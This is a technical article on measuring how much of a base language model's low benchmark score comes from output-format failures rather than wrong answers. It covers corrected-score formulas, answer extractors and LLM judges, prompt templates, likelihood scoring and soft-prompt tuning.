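The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method that the researchers measured in a single run. In one such comparison, they selected 15,607 examples for the structure of their reasoning and expected a gain of more than 2 points over a random selection of the same size. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0.

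The run that followed the format worst also had the worst score, but format wasn't necessarily the whole cause. When the requested line was missing, the scorer searched the rest of the text, so an answer without that line could still count. On the logic problems, changing the seed could make a model answer "unknown" to many statements that it had previously marked as true. Better extraction would not undo that change in how the model answered.

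With variation this large, a single run per dataset is weak evidence of which dataset is better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2 points. They didn't have the budget for either. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely, and pre-training may behave differently, so a developer choosing data for a base model can't apply these numbers directly.

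Small tests also add noise, even when the weights don't change. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Scores varied most on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. Many of the differences that developers hope to detect when they choose between datasets are smaller than that.

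## Measuring how much of a low score is due to format

A tester can measure how many points a model lost to format only if they have kept its outputs. With the score alone, they can still calculate what would have to be true for format to explain a low score.

### Auditing the outputs

The first step is to save the full text the model wrote, before a program trims it or extracts an answer, along with the prompt, the extracted answer, the score and the reason the generation stopped. Nobody can recover text that a stop string has cut off, as Hugging Face found with DROP.

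The second step is to read a random sample of outputs, including some that the scorer marked right. For most of the benchmarks in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the first author read only answers that the scorer had marked wrong or failed to extract. The scorer had misread 17 of 1,280 answers, 10 of them from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A check like this can't find wrong answers that the scorer marked right.

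Someone who reads a sample of 100 outputs can estimate a format rate near 60% to within about 10 points. If they find no scoring errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a reasonable design, in which people read 100 random answers from each of four datasets for each of three models, or 1,200 in all.

The reader then sorts each output by content and by form. For the seashell question, whose answer is 16, the four groups look like this:

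| | Required form | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Right content | `#### 16` | `Leigh has 16 seashells.` |
| Wrong content | `#### 18` | `Leigh has 18 seashells.` |

Writing down the model's answer before looking at the key is safer, because a reader who knows the correct answer may see it in an ambiguous output. Blank outputs and outputs cut off before any answer belong in the bottom right cell, but they should have a separate count because changing the scorer cannot recover an answer from them.

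Only some format errors prevent an answer from being scored. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a small pilot study of how models select evidence, required answers in JSON and recorded format and content separately. In its first part, 22 of 30 outputs were valid JSON, 7 had valid JSON surrounded by other text, and 1 had broken JSON with a readable answer, so all 30 could be scored for content. In the second part, the study had to exclude 3 of 40 outputs. Two of these were valid JSON but named items that didn't exist, which shows that an output can parse without meeting the format requirements.

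The third step is to compute the format rate *f* over all outputs with a program and check its results against the hand-sorted sample. The fourth is to rescore every output leniently, using the same rules for every model. The effect of rescoring can differ greatly between models. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares models' survey answers with people's. Its new parsing rules recovered 2,179 answers from nine models, and 2,119 of them came from Mistral. The parser never used the human answer that the model was supposed to match, so it couldn't favour readings that happened to be right.

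Rescoring can raise a model's score by many points. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition in solving linguistics puzzles, compares answers with the key by position, so one missing line can cause all later answers to be marked wrong. Light clean-up of the same outputs raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1. The gap between the two models hardly changed, but both gained about 14 points relative to any model whose outputs were already clean.

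The last step is to check the rescoring by hand on a new sample. The sample should include outputs whose score changed and outputs whose score didn't, since a lenient rule can miss right answers as well as accept wrong ones.

### From counts to a corrected score

Let *a* be the accuracy of the well-formed outputs, and *b* the accuracy that the malformed ones would have under lenient scoring. A share *f* of the outputs is well formed. If malformed outputs earn nothing, the strict score is

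*S* = *fa*

The corrected score *C* adds the malformed outputs that have the right content:

*C* = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*

The difference, (1 − *f*)*b*, is the number of points lost to format. Since *b* is between 0 and 1, *C* is between *S* and *S* + (1 − *f*). These bounds require no assumption about the malformed outputs, but they are wide when *f* is low. In the first SWE-bench tests, Claude 2 resolved 4.80% of the issues and 47.00% of its patches applied, so *C* is between 4.8% and 57.8%.

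A common shortcut is to divide *S* by *f*, which gives *a*. Leaving malformed outputs out of the average has the same effect. Both methods assume that the malformed outputs would have been right as often as the others, or *b* = *a*. The resulting error is

*S*/*f* − *C* = (1 − *f*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose a model attempts 500 tasks. It writes 300 well-formed outputs, of which 150 are right. The tester reads a random 50 of the 200 malformed outputs and finds that 15 have the right content.

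| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rate, *f* | 300 of 500 | 60% | ±4.3 points |
| Strict score, *S* | 150 of 500 | 30% | ±4.0 points |
| Accuracy of well-formed outputs, *a* | 150 of 300 | 50% | ±5.7 points |
| Accuracy of malformed outputs, *b* | 15 of 50 | 30% | ±12.7 points |
| Corrected score, *C* | 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30 | 42% | ±6.2 points |

The bounds alone place the corrected score between 30% and 70%. Reading 50 outputs narrows this range to between 36% and 48%. Of the 70 points the model lost under strict scoring, about 12 were due to format and the other 58 to wrong content.

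For a simple proportion *p* out of *n* outputs, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin for *C* reflects two sources of error. A different set of 500 tasks would have given a different score, which contributes a standard error of 2.21 points. Reading only a quarter of the malformed outputs contributes another 2.24. The square root of the sum of their squares is 3.15 points, which gives a margin of 6.2. If the tester read all 200 malformed outputs, only the first source would remain and the margin would fall to 4.3.

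Dividing *S* by *f* gives 50%, which is 8 points too high. The margin of 5.7 points covers only chance variation, so the interval of 44% to 56% excludes the corrected score of 42%. Adding tasks would narrow the interval but would not remove the error.

### Why hard questions break the shortcut

Hard questions tend to produce longer outputs, which are more likely to reach the length limit, drift off topic or end without an answer. If the model breaks the format mostly on questions it would get wrong anyway, *b* is lower than *a*.

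This can happen even if keeping the format is unrelated to answering correctly among questions of equal difficulty. Suppose 275 of the 500 tasks are easier and 225 are harder, and the model is right on 60% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones, whether or not it keeps the format. It keeps the format on 225 of the easier tasks and 75 of the harder ones. The well-formed outputs then contain 135 + 15 = 150 right answers, or 50%, and the malformed ones contain 30 + 30 = 60, or 30%. These numbers match the table.

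If the tester divides within each group before combining the groups, the result is 60% for the easier tasks, 20% for the harder ones and 42% overall, which is correct. In practice, nobody can group tasks by difficulty so exactly, but grouping them by subject or by the length of the reference solution would probably remove part of the error.

There is good evidence that format rates fall on harder tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) gave 15 tests to 36 instruction-tuned models and asked them to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A search pattern failed to find an answer in 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's outputs on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and in 25.2% on the much harder GPQA. The failure rate was 2.6% on MMLU and 16.1% on MMLU-Pro. These comparisons are between tests, so they don't show how much *a* and *b*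 differ within a single test.

The same study also estimated the points lost to unreadable answers. On five mathematics tests, Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points this way, and over 60% of its outputs were unreadable. Since this loss equals (1 − *f*)*b*, fewer than half of the unreadable outputs can have been correct. Llama-3 70B still fell by an average of 13 places among the 36 models.

The difference between *a* and *b* can also have the opposite sign. A model may give the required short answer when it guesses and write an untidy page of working when it solves the problem properly. Dividing by *f* then gives too low a score.

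### What a score of 9.4 would imply

Xiaomi's table gives DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base 9.4% on SWE-Bench and its predecessor, V3.1-Base, 24.8%. If V3.2-Exp's true accuracy were also 24.8%, and its malformed edits would have been right as often as its well-formed ones, its format rate would have to be

*f* = 9.4 / 24.8 = 38%

This calculation depends on unconfirmed assumptions. Xiaomi reports no format rate, and nobody has shown that the two base models are equally good at repairing code.

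The well-formed edits must supply 9.4 points and the malformed ones the other 15.4. Without the second assumption, the format rate *f* could in principle be as low as 9.4%, if every well-formed edit were right, or as high as 84.6%, if every malformed one were. Less extreme accuracies keep it closer to 38%. For example, *f* would be 27% if 35% of the well-formed edits were right, and 47% if 20% were.

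Chance also gives the 38% a margin of error of about 12 points, assuming the test had 500 tasks and the errors in the two scores are independent. Xiaomi's SWE-Bench scores are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 tasks.

The calculation also treats 24.8% as V3.1's underlying accuracy, meaning its accuracy apart from format failures, but V3.1 may have written malformed edits too. If both models have the same underlying accuracy, the 38% is V3.2-Exp's rate of well-formed edits divided by V3.1's. For example, if 80% of V3.1's edits were well-formed, about 30% of V3.2-Exp's would be.

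### The format-bias estimator

*LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the method of dividing by the format rate. The definition uses *n* questions with correct answers *y*ᵢ, outputs *ŷ*ᵢ, a required format *C* (not the corrected score above) and a measure *E*, such as accuracy. *F*_C(*ŷ*ᵢ) is 1 if an output satisfies the format and 0 otherwise. Ext_C is the program that extracts answers, and OracExt_C is an ideal extractor that always finds the answer, whatever its form.

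FI_C = (100/*n*) Σ *F*_C(*ŷ*ᵢ)

SysE = (1/*n*) Σ *E*(*y*ᵢ, Ext_C(*ŷ*ᵢ)) · *F*_C(*ŷ*ᵢ)

TrueE = (1/*n*) Σ *E*(*y*ᵢ, OracExt_C(*ŷ*ᵢ))

EstTrueE = SysE · 100/FI_C if FI_C ≠ 0, and 0 if FI_C = 0

In the notation used earlier, FI_C/100 is *f*, SysE is the strict score *S*, TrueE is the corrected score and EstTrueE is *S*/*f*. To measure format bias, Do and colleagues compute EstTrueE for *k* different formats and take the variance, where *μ* is the mean of the *k* values:

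BiasF_o = (1/*k*) Σ (EstTrueEᵢ − *μ*)²

The paper offers a proof that EstTrueE approaches TrueE as the number of well-formed answers grows. The proof treats those answers as a random sample of all the model's answers, which amounts to assuming *b* = *a*. A further condition sets the lowest format rate at which the estimate is reliable:

*f* ≥ 1 / (1 + *n*(*ε*/(*vs*))²)

Here *ε* is the acceptable margin of error, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores of the well-formed answers, and *v* is the critical value of the t-distribution, about 2 for a 95% interval. The condition accounts for chance variation but not for a difference between *a* and *b*.

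One of the paper's own results shows the problem. On yes-or-no questions about sports, Mistral-7B had a strict score of 21.2% and a format rate of 27.6%, so its EstTrueE was 76.8%. These percentages fit a test of 250 questions, with 69 well-formed answers, 53 of them right. With a 5-point margin, the reliability condition would require a format rate of about 54%, roughly twice the actual rate. The bounds are 21.2% if every malformed answer was wrong and 93.6% if every one was right. If half of them were right, as expected from guessing, the corrected score would be 57.4%, almost 20 points below the estimate.

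BiasF_o is also poorly suited to an audit because it divides out the format rate, so it detects changes in the accuracy of well-formed answers but not format failures themselves. A model that is right in half of its well-formed answers under each of two formats has a bias of 0, even if it follows one format every time and the other only 20% of the time.

Setting EstTrueE to 0 when no output is well formed can inflate the variance between formats. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral averaged 58.69% when it had to answer with a letter and 4.22% when it had to write out the option. The bias, which is the variance of these two averages, is 742 squared percentage points. Two of the four results behind the 4.22% are zeros from the sports questions, where 0% and 1.6% of the outputs were well formed. Without the sports questions, the bias would be about 386.

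### Patterns, trained extractors and judges

Estimating *b* for more than a few hundred outputs requires a program that can read malformed answers. The easiest option is a looser search pattern, which anyone can inspect and rerun, but its results depend on which phrasings its developer thought of. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K with the patterns from three public testing programs.

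Rule-based extraction works worst when an answer can take many forms. *The Format Tax* (2026), a study of how structured output affects reasoning, found that this method was reliable for multiple-choice letters. On MATH-500, it kept missing correct answers in unexpected markup, even with a program that recognizes equivalent formulas, so the study switched to a language model as judge.

A trained extractor is a language model fine-tuned to find the final answer in a text. The xFinder models receive the question, the output, the type of answer and the possible answers, and return one of those answers or "[No valid answer]". Yu and colleagues trained them on 26,900 labelled outputs, some of them from prompts with five examples. On 11 tasks not used in training, the smallest xFinder, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the best set of patterns.

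Molfese and colleagues have since tested xFinder independently in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025). Four people read 1,000 outputs by eight small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The table gives each method's agreement with these readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Method | Free answer | Reasoning first | Format stated in prompt | Few-shot prompt |
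|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Likelihood scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Second human reader | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

With few-shot prompts, patterns did as well as the trained extractors. xFinder did better than patterns when models could answer freely or reasoned first, though both methods did worst when models reasoned first. The few-shot result may not carry over to base models. The models in this study were trained for conversation, and the prompts presented the examples as earlier turns, so the models were unlikely to continue into another question after answering.

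A language model used as a judge gets the question, the output and the reference answer, and decides whether the output is right. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a large model as the judge to label outputs on all 15 tests. They prompted it to consider only the final answer, ignore the reasoning before it, and rely on the reference rather than outside knowledge. Eleven people checked 3,212 of its labels and agreed with 97.5% of them.

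Small judges can be unreliable without training. On MMLU, untrained Qwen-3 models matched the large judge's labels only 50.2% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters, but 98.6% of the time with 14 billion. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model specifically for this task. It reached 97.7% on multiple-choice questions (compared with 88.8% for patterns), 89.2% on questions about a passage (73.0% for patterns) and 93.9% on mathematics (87.3% for patterns).

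A tester should rescore at least every output with a strict score of zero. Sending a judge only the outputs in which a pattern finds no answer costs less, but it misses answers that the pattern finds and then fails to match with the key. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this with their small model, agreement rose only to 90.5%, 75.2% and 89.9%. Most of the errors came from failed matches. On multiple-choice tests, for instance, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.3 points to failed matches and only 0.5 to failed extraction.

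### A base model that went from 0% to 85%

The largest gap comes from Strozzi (2026), *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, which tested Qwen3.5 models on 200 reasoning tasks before and after fine-tuning, with and without a written procedure in the prompt. Under the original mixed scoring, 167 tasks required a line beginning "ANSWER:", and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the other 33. Strozzi then had Claude Opus 4.7 score all 200. The table shows the scores without the procedure and before Strozzi's fine-tuning.

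| Model | Mixed scoring | Judge for every task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 62.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 95.5% |

The largest Qwen model moved from last place to second. With the procedure in the prompt, it again scored 0 of 200 under mixed scoring, but 84.0% with the judge. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave it 85.0% without the procedure and 80.5% with it. The two judges' verdicts matched 93.25% of the time. Strozzi calls the models "base" because they are the starting points for fine-tuning, and the paper's reference list links to Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

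The missing "ANSWER:" line can't fully explain the zero. Strozzi attributes the score to it, and spot checks did find correct reasoning without the line, but the model also scored zero on the 33 tasks that already had a judge and didn't need the line. At a success rate of 85%, it should have passed about 28 of those tasks, for an overall score of 14%.

Strozzi also generated new outputs for the second score, so the first set may have had another fault, such as blank or truncated text. The rows for Qwen3.5-0.8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are better measurements because Strozzi rescored existing outputs for those models. Format lowered their scores by about 4 and 17 points, respectively.

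### When lenient scoring gives too much credit

A rule that accepts more forms will also accept some answers that the model never gave. If a solution to the seashell question reaches 16 partway through but concludes with 18, a scorer that looks for the key, 16, anywhere in the text marks it right. A rule that accepts any capital letter from A to D counts "A desert is dry" as a choice of option A. If 60 of 500 outputs contain no real answer and such a rule assigns them letters at random, about 15 will be marked right by chance, which adds 3 percentage points to the corrected score.

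Several answers in one output cause a similar problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that models answering open questions often name several candidates without choosing one. The judge, instructed not to construct an answer from such passing mentions, found no answer in about 2% of the open-ended outputs, compared with 0.02% of the multiple-choice ones. If a base model keeps generating text after its answer, the tester should cut the output where the next question begins before scoring it. Otherwise, the scorer may give credit for an answer to a different question.

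Trained extractors handle these cases badly. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 outputs whose reasoning contradicts the final answer and 1,000 that argue for several answers. The larger xFinder model marked only 1.9% of the first group and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer. Such outputs are probably much rarer in ordinary tests, but they are more common among malformed outputs than among others.

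An extractor may even answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave the larger xFinder deliberately ambiguous responses to ARC-Challenge questions. For one wording of those responses, it returned a letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters were correct, far more than guessing would produce. The model under test would have received credit for correct answers that came from the extractor.

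A hand-labelled sample makes it possible to correct for both kinds of error. Let *q*₁ be the share of right answers that the lenient scorer accepts, *q*₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and *θ* the true accuracy. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of outputs that the scorer accepts is

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language-model judges:

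*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a lenient scorer accepts 44.5% of the 500 outputs in the earlier example. In the hand-labelled sample, it accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 92% of wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.445 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.95 − 1), or 42%.

The formula works poorly with a weak scorer. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of 1 point in *p* becomes an error of 5 points in *θ*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a tester can reuse one labelled sample for several models only if the scorer has the same error rates on all of them. Those rates probably differ when the models break the format in different ways, since a scorer may read one model's boxed answers perfectly and misread another's lists of candidates.

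The alternative is to label some outputs from each model. One method, PPI++, starts from the accuracy in the model's own labelled sample, *Y*, and adjusts it by comparing the scorer's acceptance rate on the full test with its rate on that sample:

*θ* = *Y* + *λ*(*p*_test − *p*_sample)

The tester chooses *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a scorer that is little better than chance gets a *λ* near 0. This requires more reading, but errors specific to one model no longer carry over to the others.

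## Repeating the test so that format matters less

Lenient rescoring of saved outputs takes very little effort, but it can only find answers that are in those outputs. If a base model never reached an answer, the tester has to rerun the test in a way that depends less on format. The table lists four ways to do this. The first two need only a new run, and the other two also need training.

| Remedy | Extra cost | What it removes | What it may add | Where it can't be used |
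|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | One new run | Missing answers and text that runs on | An advantage for models that the prompt suits | Where a few examples can't convey the form |
| Likelihood scoring | One new run, with no text to generate | The need to write anything | A dependence on the wording of the set answers | Where the output has to work, as a patch does |
| Soft-prompt tuning | Minutes of training per model and test | Most remaining format failures | A little practice on the task | Closed models, and tests without training examples |
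| Equal training on the task | Up to hours of training per model and test | Differences in earlier practice | Skill the model didn't have before | The same cases |

### A lighter prompt

Testers sometimes give base models a prompt designed for post-trained ones. Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, use a typical example as their baseline. It opens with "You're a {domain} expert", asks for step-by-step reasoning and tells the model to put its final answer in a box. Their own template drops the instructions and labels the parts of the text:

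```
Problem: {question}
Solution: Let's think step by step. {working}
The final answer is \boxed{answer}
```

The prompt contains several solved problems in this layout, then the new problem, and ends after its "Solution:". Generation stops at the string "Problem:". Like the opening words that RULER supplies, this layout makes the required form the natural continuation.

To check whether the template ranks models better, Luan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, the measure that was −0.6 for the six Norwegian models. If two rankings put *P* of the pairs among *n* models in the same order,

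τ = 4*P* / (*n*(*n* − 1)) − 1

Six models form 15 pairs. If the rankings agree on 11 of them, τ is 44/30 − 1, or 0.467. If they agree on 14, τ is 0.867.

One ranking was of six Llama base models and the other was of their post-trained versions. With the instruction prompt and no examples, the rank correlation (τ) between the two averaged 0.412 over six benchmarks. With the light template, examples and stop string, it averaged 0.778. On three of the benchmarks, the rankings agreed on the order of 14 pairs of models instead of 11.

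Some of this agreement is easy to get, because the models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters and almost any sound test would put the largest above the smallest. The 0.412 also comes from a prompt without examples, so the rise doesn't show how much better the method is than an ordinary few-shot test.

Choosing between checkpoints is harder because they are more alike. Luan and colleagues fine-tuned 16 of their own checkpoints in the same way and compared the rankings before and after. The average τ rose from 0.073 to 0.261, so 63% of the pairs were in the right order, up from 54%. But on MGSM_zh, a set of school mathematics problems in Chinese, τ fell from 0.050 to −0.150.

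They also used τ to measure how consistently a model's scores rise during training, where 1 means that every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one. Over nine benchmarks, average τ rose from 0.423 to 0.552 for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 0.566 to 0.648 for one with 2 billion. In the smaller model, most of the improvement came from three multiple-choice benchmarks, where τ rose from 0.591 to 0.839 after a change to the likelihood scoring. On the six benchmarks with written answers, it rose only from 0.340 to 0.409.

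On Minerva Math, the smaller model's τ fell from 0.264 to 0.089. Luan and colleagues suggest that the benchmark may be too hard for models of this size or with so little training. A steady rise doesn't prove that a test is good, since a rising format rate alone can produce one.

The new prompt also changes more than the format of the answers. Luan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a base model's outputs regardless of format. The strict scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B.

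| Benchmark | Instruction prompt, usual scorer | Instruction prompt, judge | Light template, usual scorer | Light template, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMath | 20.58 | 22.67 | 53.47 | 53.91 |
| Gaokao2023EN | 1.04 | 4.94 | 23.38 | 24.42 |
| CollegeMath | 2.91 | 9.94 | 18.86 | 24.41 |

On CMath, switching from the instruction prompt to the one with solved examples raised the usual score by 32.9 points and the judge's score by 31.2. If the instruction prompt had spoiled only the form of the answers, the judge would have given both prompts about the same score. Nearly all the answers gained with the new prompt were therefore wrong or missing in the old outputs, so rescoring those outputs would not have recovered them. The solved examples may also have shown the model how to work through a problem, in which case part of the rise has nothing to do with format.

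No prompt suits every model. The light template with examples gave the highest of four scores in 28 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and seven of the eight exceptions involved Qwen2.5 models. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.87% with the instruction prompt and examples, but 23.53% with the light template. Using the light template for every model would therefore lower Qwen2.5-7B's score on this benchmark by about 14 points.

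Picking the best prompt for each model can inflate its score. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, warn that when testers choose a prompt using the test questions, the winning score may not predict performance on new ones. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 200 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with each. The standard error of each score is 3.5 points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 55%. An equally accurate model tested with a single prompt would average 50%. The tester can avoid this by choosing each model's prompt on one set of questions, trying the same number of prompts for each model, and reporting the scores on another set.

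*InfiX-V1* describes how InfiX AI tunes one set of shared settings for each benchmark instead of running a separate search for each model. But if a developer tunes mainly on its own model's outputs, the settings will tend to favour that model.

### Letters, whole answers and bits per byte

Likelihood scores depend on which text the program compares. When the prompt lists lettered answers, the program compares the likelihoods of the letters. In fill-in-the-blank (cloze) scoring, the prompt omits the list and the program compares the likelihoods of the full answers. BOSE uses cloze scoring for multiple-choice tests and picks the answer whose tokens are the most probable on average.

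A third measure, bits per byte, needs only the correct text. For a text of *B* bytes (in plain English, one byte per character) split into the tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it is

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ p(*a*ᵢ | everything before *a*ᵢ)

Lower is better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes it possible to compare models whose tokenizers split the text differently.

The three methods can give different results. The table gives invented probabilities for two models asked to name the capital of China, with Beijing as option A and Shanghai as option B.

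| Method | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, A and B | 0.30 and 0.34, wrong | 0.60 and 0.10, right |
| Whole answers, Beijing and Shanghai | 0.50 and 0.02, right | 0.25 and 0.02, right |
| Bits per byte for " Beijing", 8 bytes | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Model 2 does better when the test scores letters, the models tie when it scores whole answers, and Model 1 does better on bits per byte. Model 1 assigns a higher probability to the right city but handles lettered questions worse. Bits per byte also shows small improvements before they change which answer ranks first, so it is useful for comparing early checkpoints.

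The ranking of real models can also change with the format. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.5% on an open-ended version of a task and the 70B model scored 90.0%. With lettered options, they scored 62.5% and 68.5%, so the larger model moved ahead. The test counted an answer as correct only if the right token was the most probable of all tokens, so some of the drop may come from models putting a word before the letter.

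The ability to answer questions with lettered options also develops later in training. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a model and found that fill-in-the-blank questions became usable after 70,000 steps, lettered questions after 99,000, and a negated version of the lettered questions only after 868,000. A developer who tests a checkpoint at 80,000 steps with lettered options could conclude that the model knows almost nothing.

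Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured the effect on 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). They compared models trained before and after November 2023, adjusting for pre-training compute. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Fill-in-the-blank | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
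| HellaSwag, a test of common sense | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

None of the fill-in-the-blank gaps is statistically significant. The newer models apparently had more practice with lettered questions rather than more knowledge. Memorized test questions are an unlikely explanation, because the advantage appeared and disappeared with the layout. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore prefer fill-in-the-blank scoring for predicting how knowledge scores will grow with computing power. They note that this agrees with OLMES, a testing standard that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2024 to reduce variation from formatting and scoring choices.

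Fill-in-the-blank scoring doesn't suit questions such as "Which of these statements is false?", which make no sense without the list of options. A model may also assign much of the probability to another wording of the correct answer, such as "Peking" instead of "Beijing", which lowers the probability of the listed wording.

These limits are much more serious for a SWE-Bench patch. A tester could compute the bits per byte of the developers' fix, but many different patches can resolve an issue, and a model that assigns higher probability to another correct patch would score badly. The measure also averages over the whole text, while a single wrong token can make a patch fail.

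Suppose the fix has 200 tokens and 800 bytes. Model P gives every correct token a probability of 0.95, so its total loss is 14.8 bits, or 0.0185 bits per byte. Model Q gives 199 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.999 but the remaining one only 0.01, because it puts most of the probability on `<` where the fix has `<=`. Its total loss is 6.9 bits, or 0.0087 bits per byte, less than half of P's. Yet if both models write the most probable token at each step, P produces the correct patch and Q produces a bug.

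Likelihood scoring also supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A low loss on the reference patch suggests that the model understands the code and the issue, but only applying the model's own patch and running the tests can show whether that patch works.

### Ten trained vectors before the question

Soft-prompt tuning replaces the search for better wording with a short training run. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, which in a typical model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 numbers. The method puts a few extra vectors *S* in front of the vectors *E*(*X*) for the actual text *X*:

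*Z* = [*S* ; *E*(*X*)]

The extra vectors don't need to correspond to any words. In each training step, the program puts *S* in front of several training questions and measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answers in the required form. It then calculates which small changes to *S* would raise that probability, and applies them. The model's weights stay frozen. At test time, the same *S* goes in front of every question.

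Erkan and four co-authors trained 10 vectors for 80 steps, using about 640 examples. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so they trained about 41,000 numbers in total, or 0.0006% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training takes about a minute and a half for a model of that size. They kept the training this small to leave enough capacity for learning a format but not the task.

The experiments covered seven models and seven datasets, and measured knowledge and format separately. On multiple-choice questions, a model showed knowledge if it gave the right option the highest likelihood, and followed the format if its written answer exactly matched one of the options. On open questions, a language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the response and whether the response had the required form.

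According to Erkan's blog post, format-following levelled off at 90% to 100% after about 40 steps when the model only had to copy an option with its letter. It took about 80 steps when the model had to write a marked number, a short trivia answer or a formula in LaTeX.

Knowledge scores stayed flat, which is fairly good evidence that the tuning taught little else. But the judge accepts a right answer anywhere in the response, so the looping seashell output could count as correct before tuning even though it also gives 8. The scores therefore wouldn't show whether tuning taught a model to choose the better of two answers.

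Developers mainly want to know which base model will be best after post-training. Erkan and co-authors counted how many swaps of neighbouring models would turn the base-model ranking into the post-trained one. This count equals the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, so it gives the same information as Kendall's τ. One ranking of untuned models was about 11 swaps away. If that ranking included all seven models, which form 21 pairs, it was no better than a random order. Scores from tuned base models predicted the post-trained ranking more reliably than scores from untuned models prompted with no examples or with three, and were also closer to the post-trained models' scores.

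The few-shot baseline was weak, however. The untuned models' exact-match scores were near zero on most datasets, with so many ties that the sorting program defaulted to alphabetical order. Base models do much better in other few-shot tests, such as those in *No Second Run*. Erkan's results therefore don't show how much tuning adds when the prompt already has a light template and a stop string, and the scorer is tolerant.

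The method also needs training examples and access to the model's internals. The open-ended formats in the experiments were short, and none required copying several lines of source code exactly. In a needle test with 128,000 tokens, the trained vectors would be at the far end of the input from the answer. They might lose influence over that distance, but a model could also learn to attend to them. The experiments didn't test either possibility.

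### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give every model so much practice that earlier differences in practice should no longer matter. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 base models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*

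Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pre-training compute and *r* is the score from guessing. Scores stay at *r* until log *C* reaches *c*ₑ, then rise with slope *α*. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead for the same compute.

Before fine-tuning, newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both tests used five solved examples, so examples alone hadn't evened out the differences. After fine-tuning, the gap was 0.5 points on each test and no longer statistically significant, because the older models had improved much more.

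Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the method by creating a gap among older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test. The adjustment can therefore remove nearly all of an advantage known to come from training on the task.

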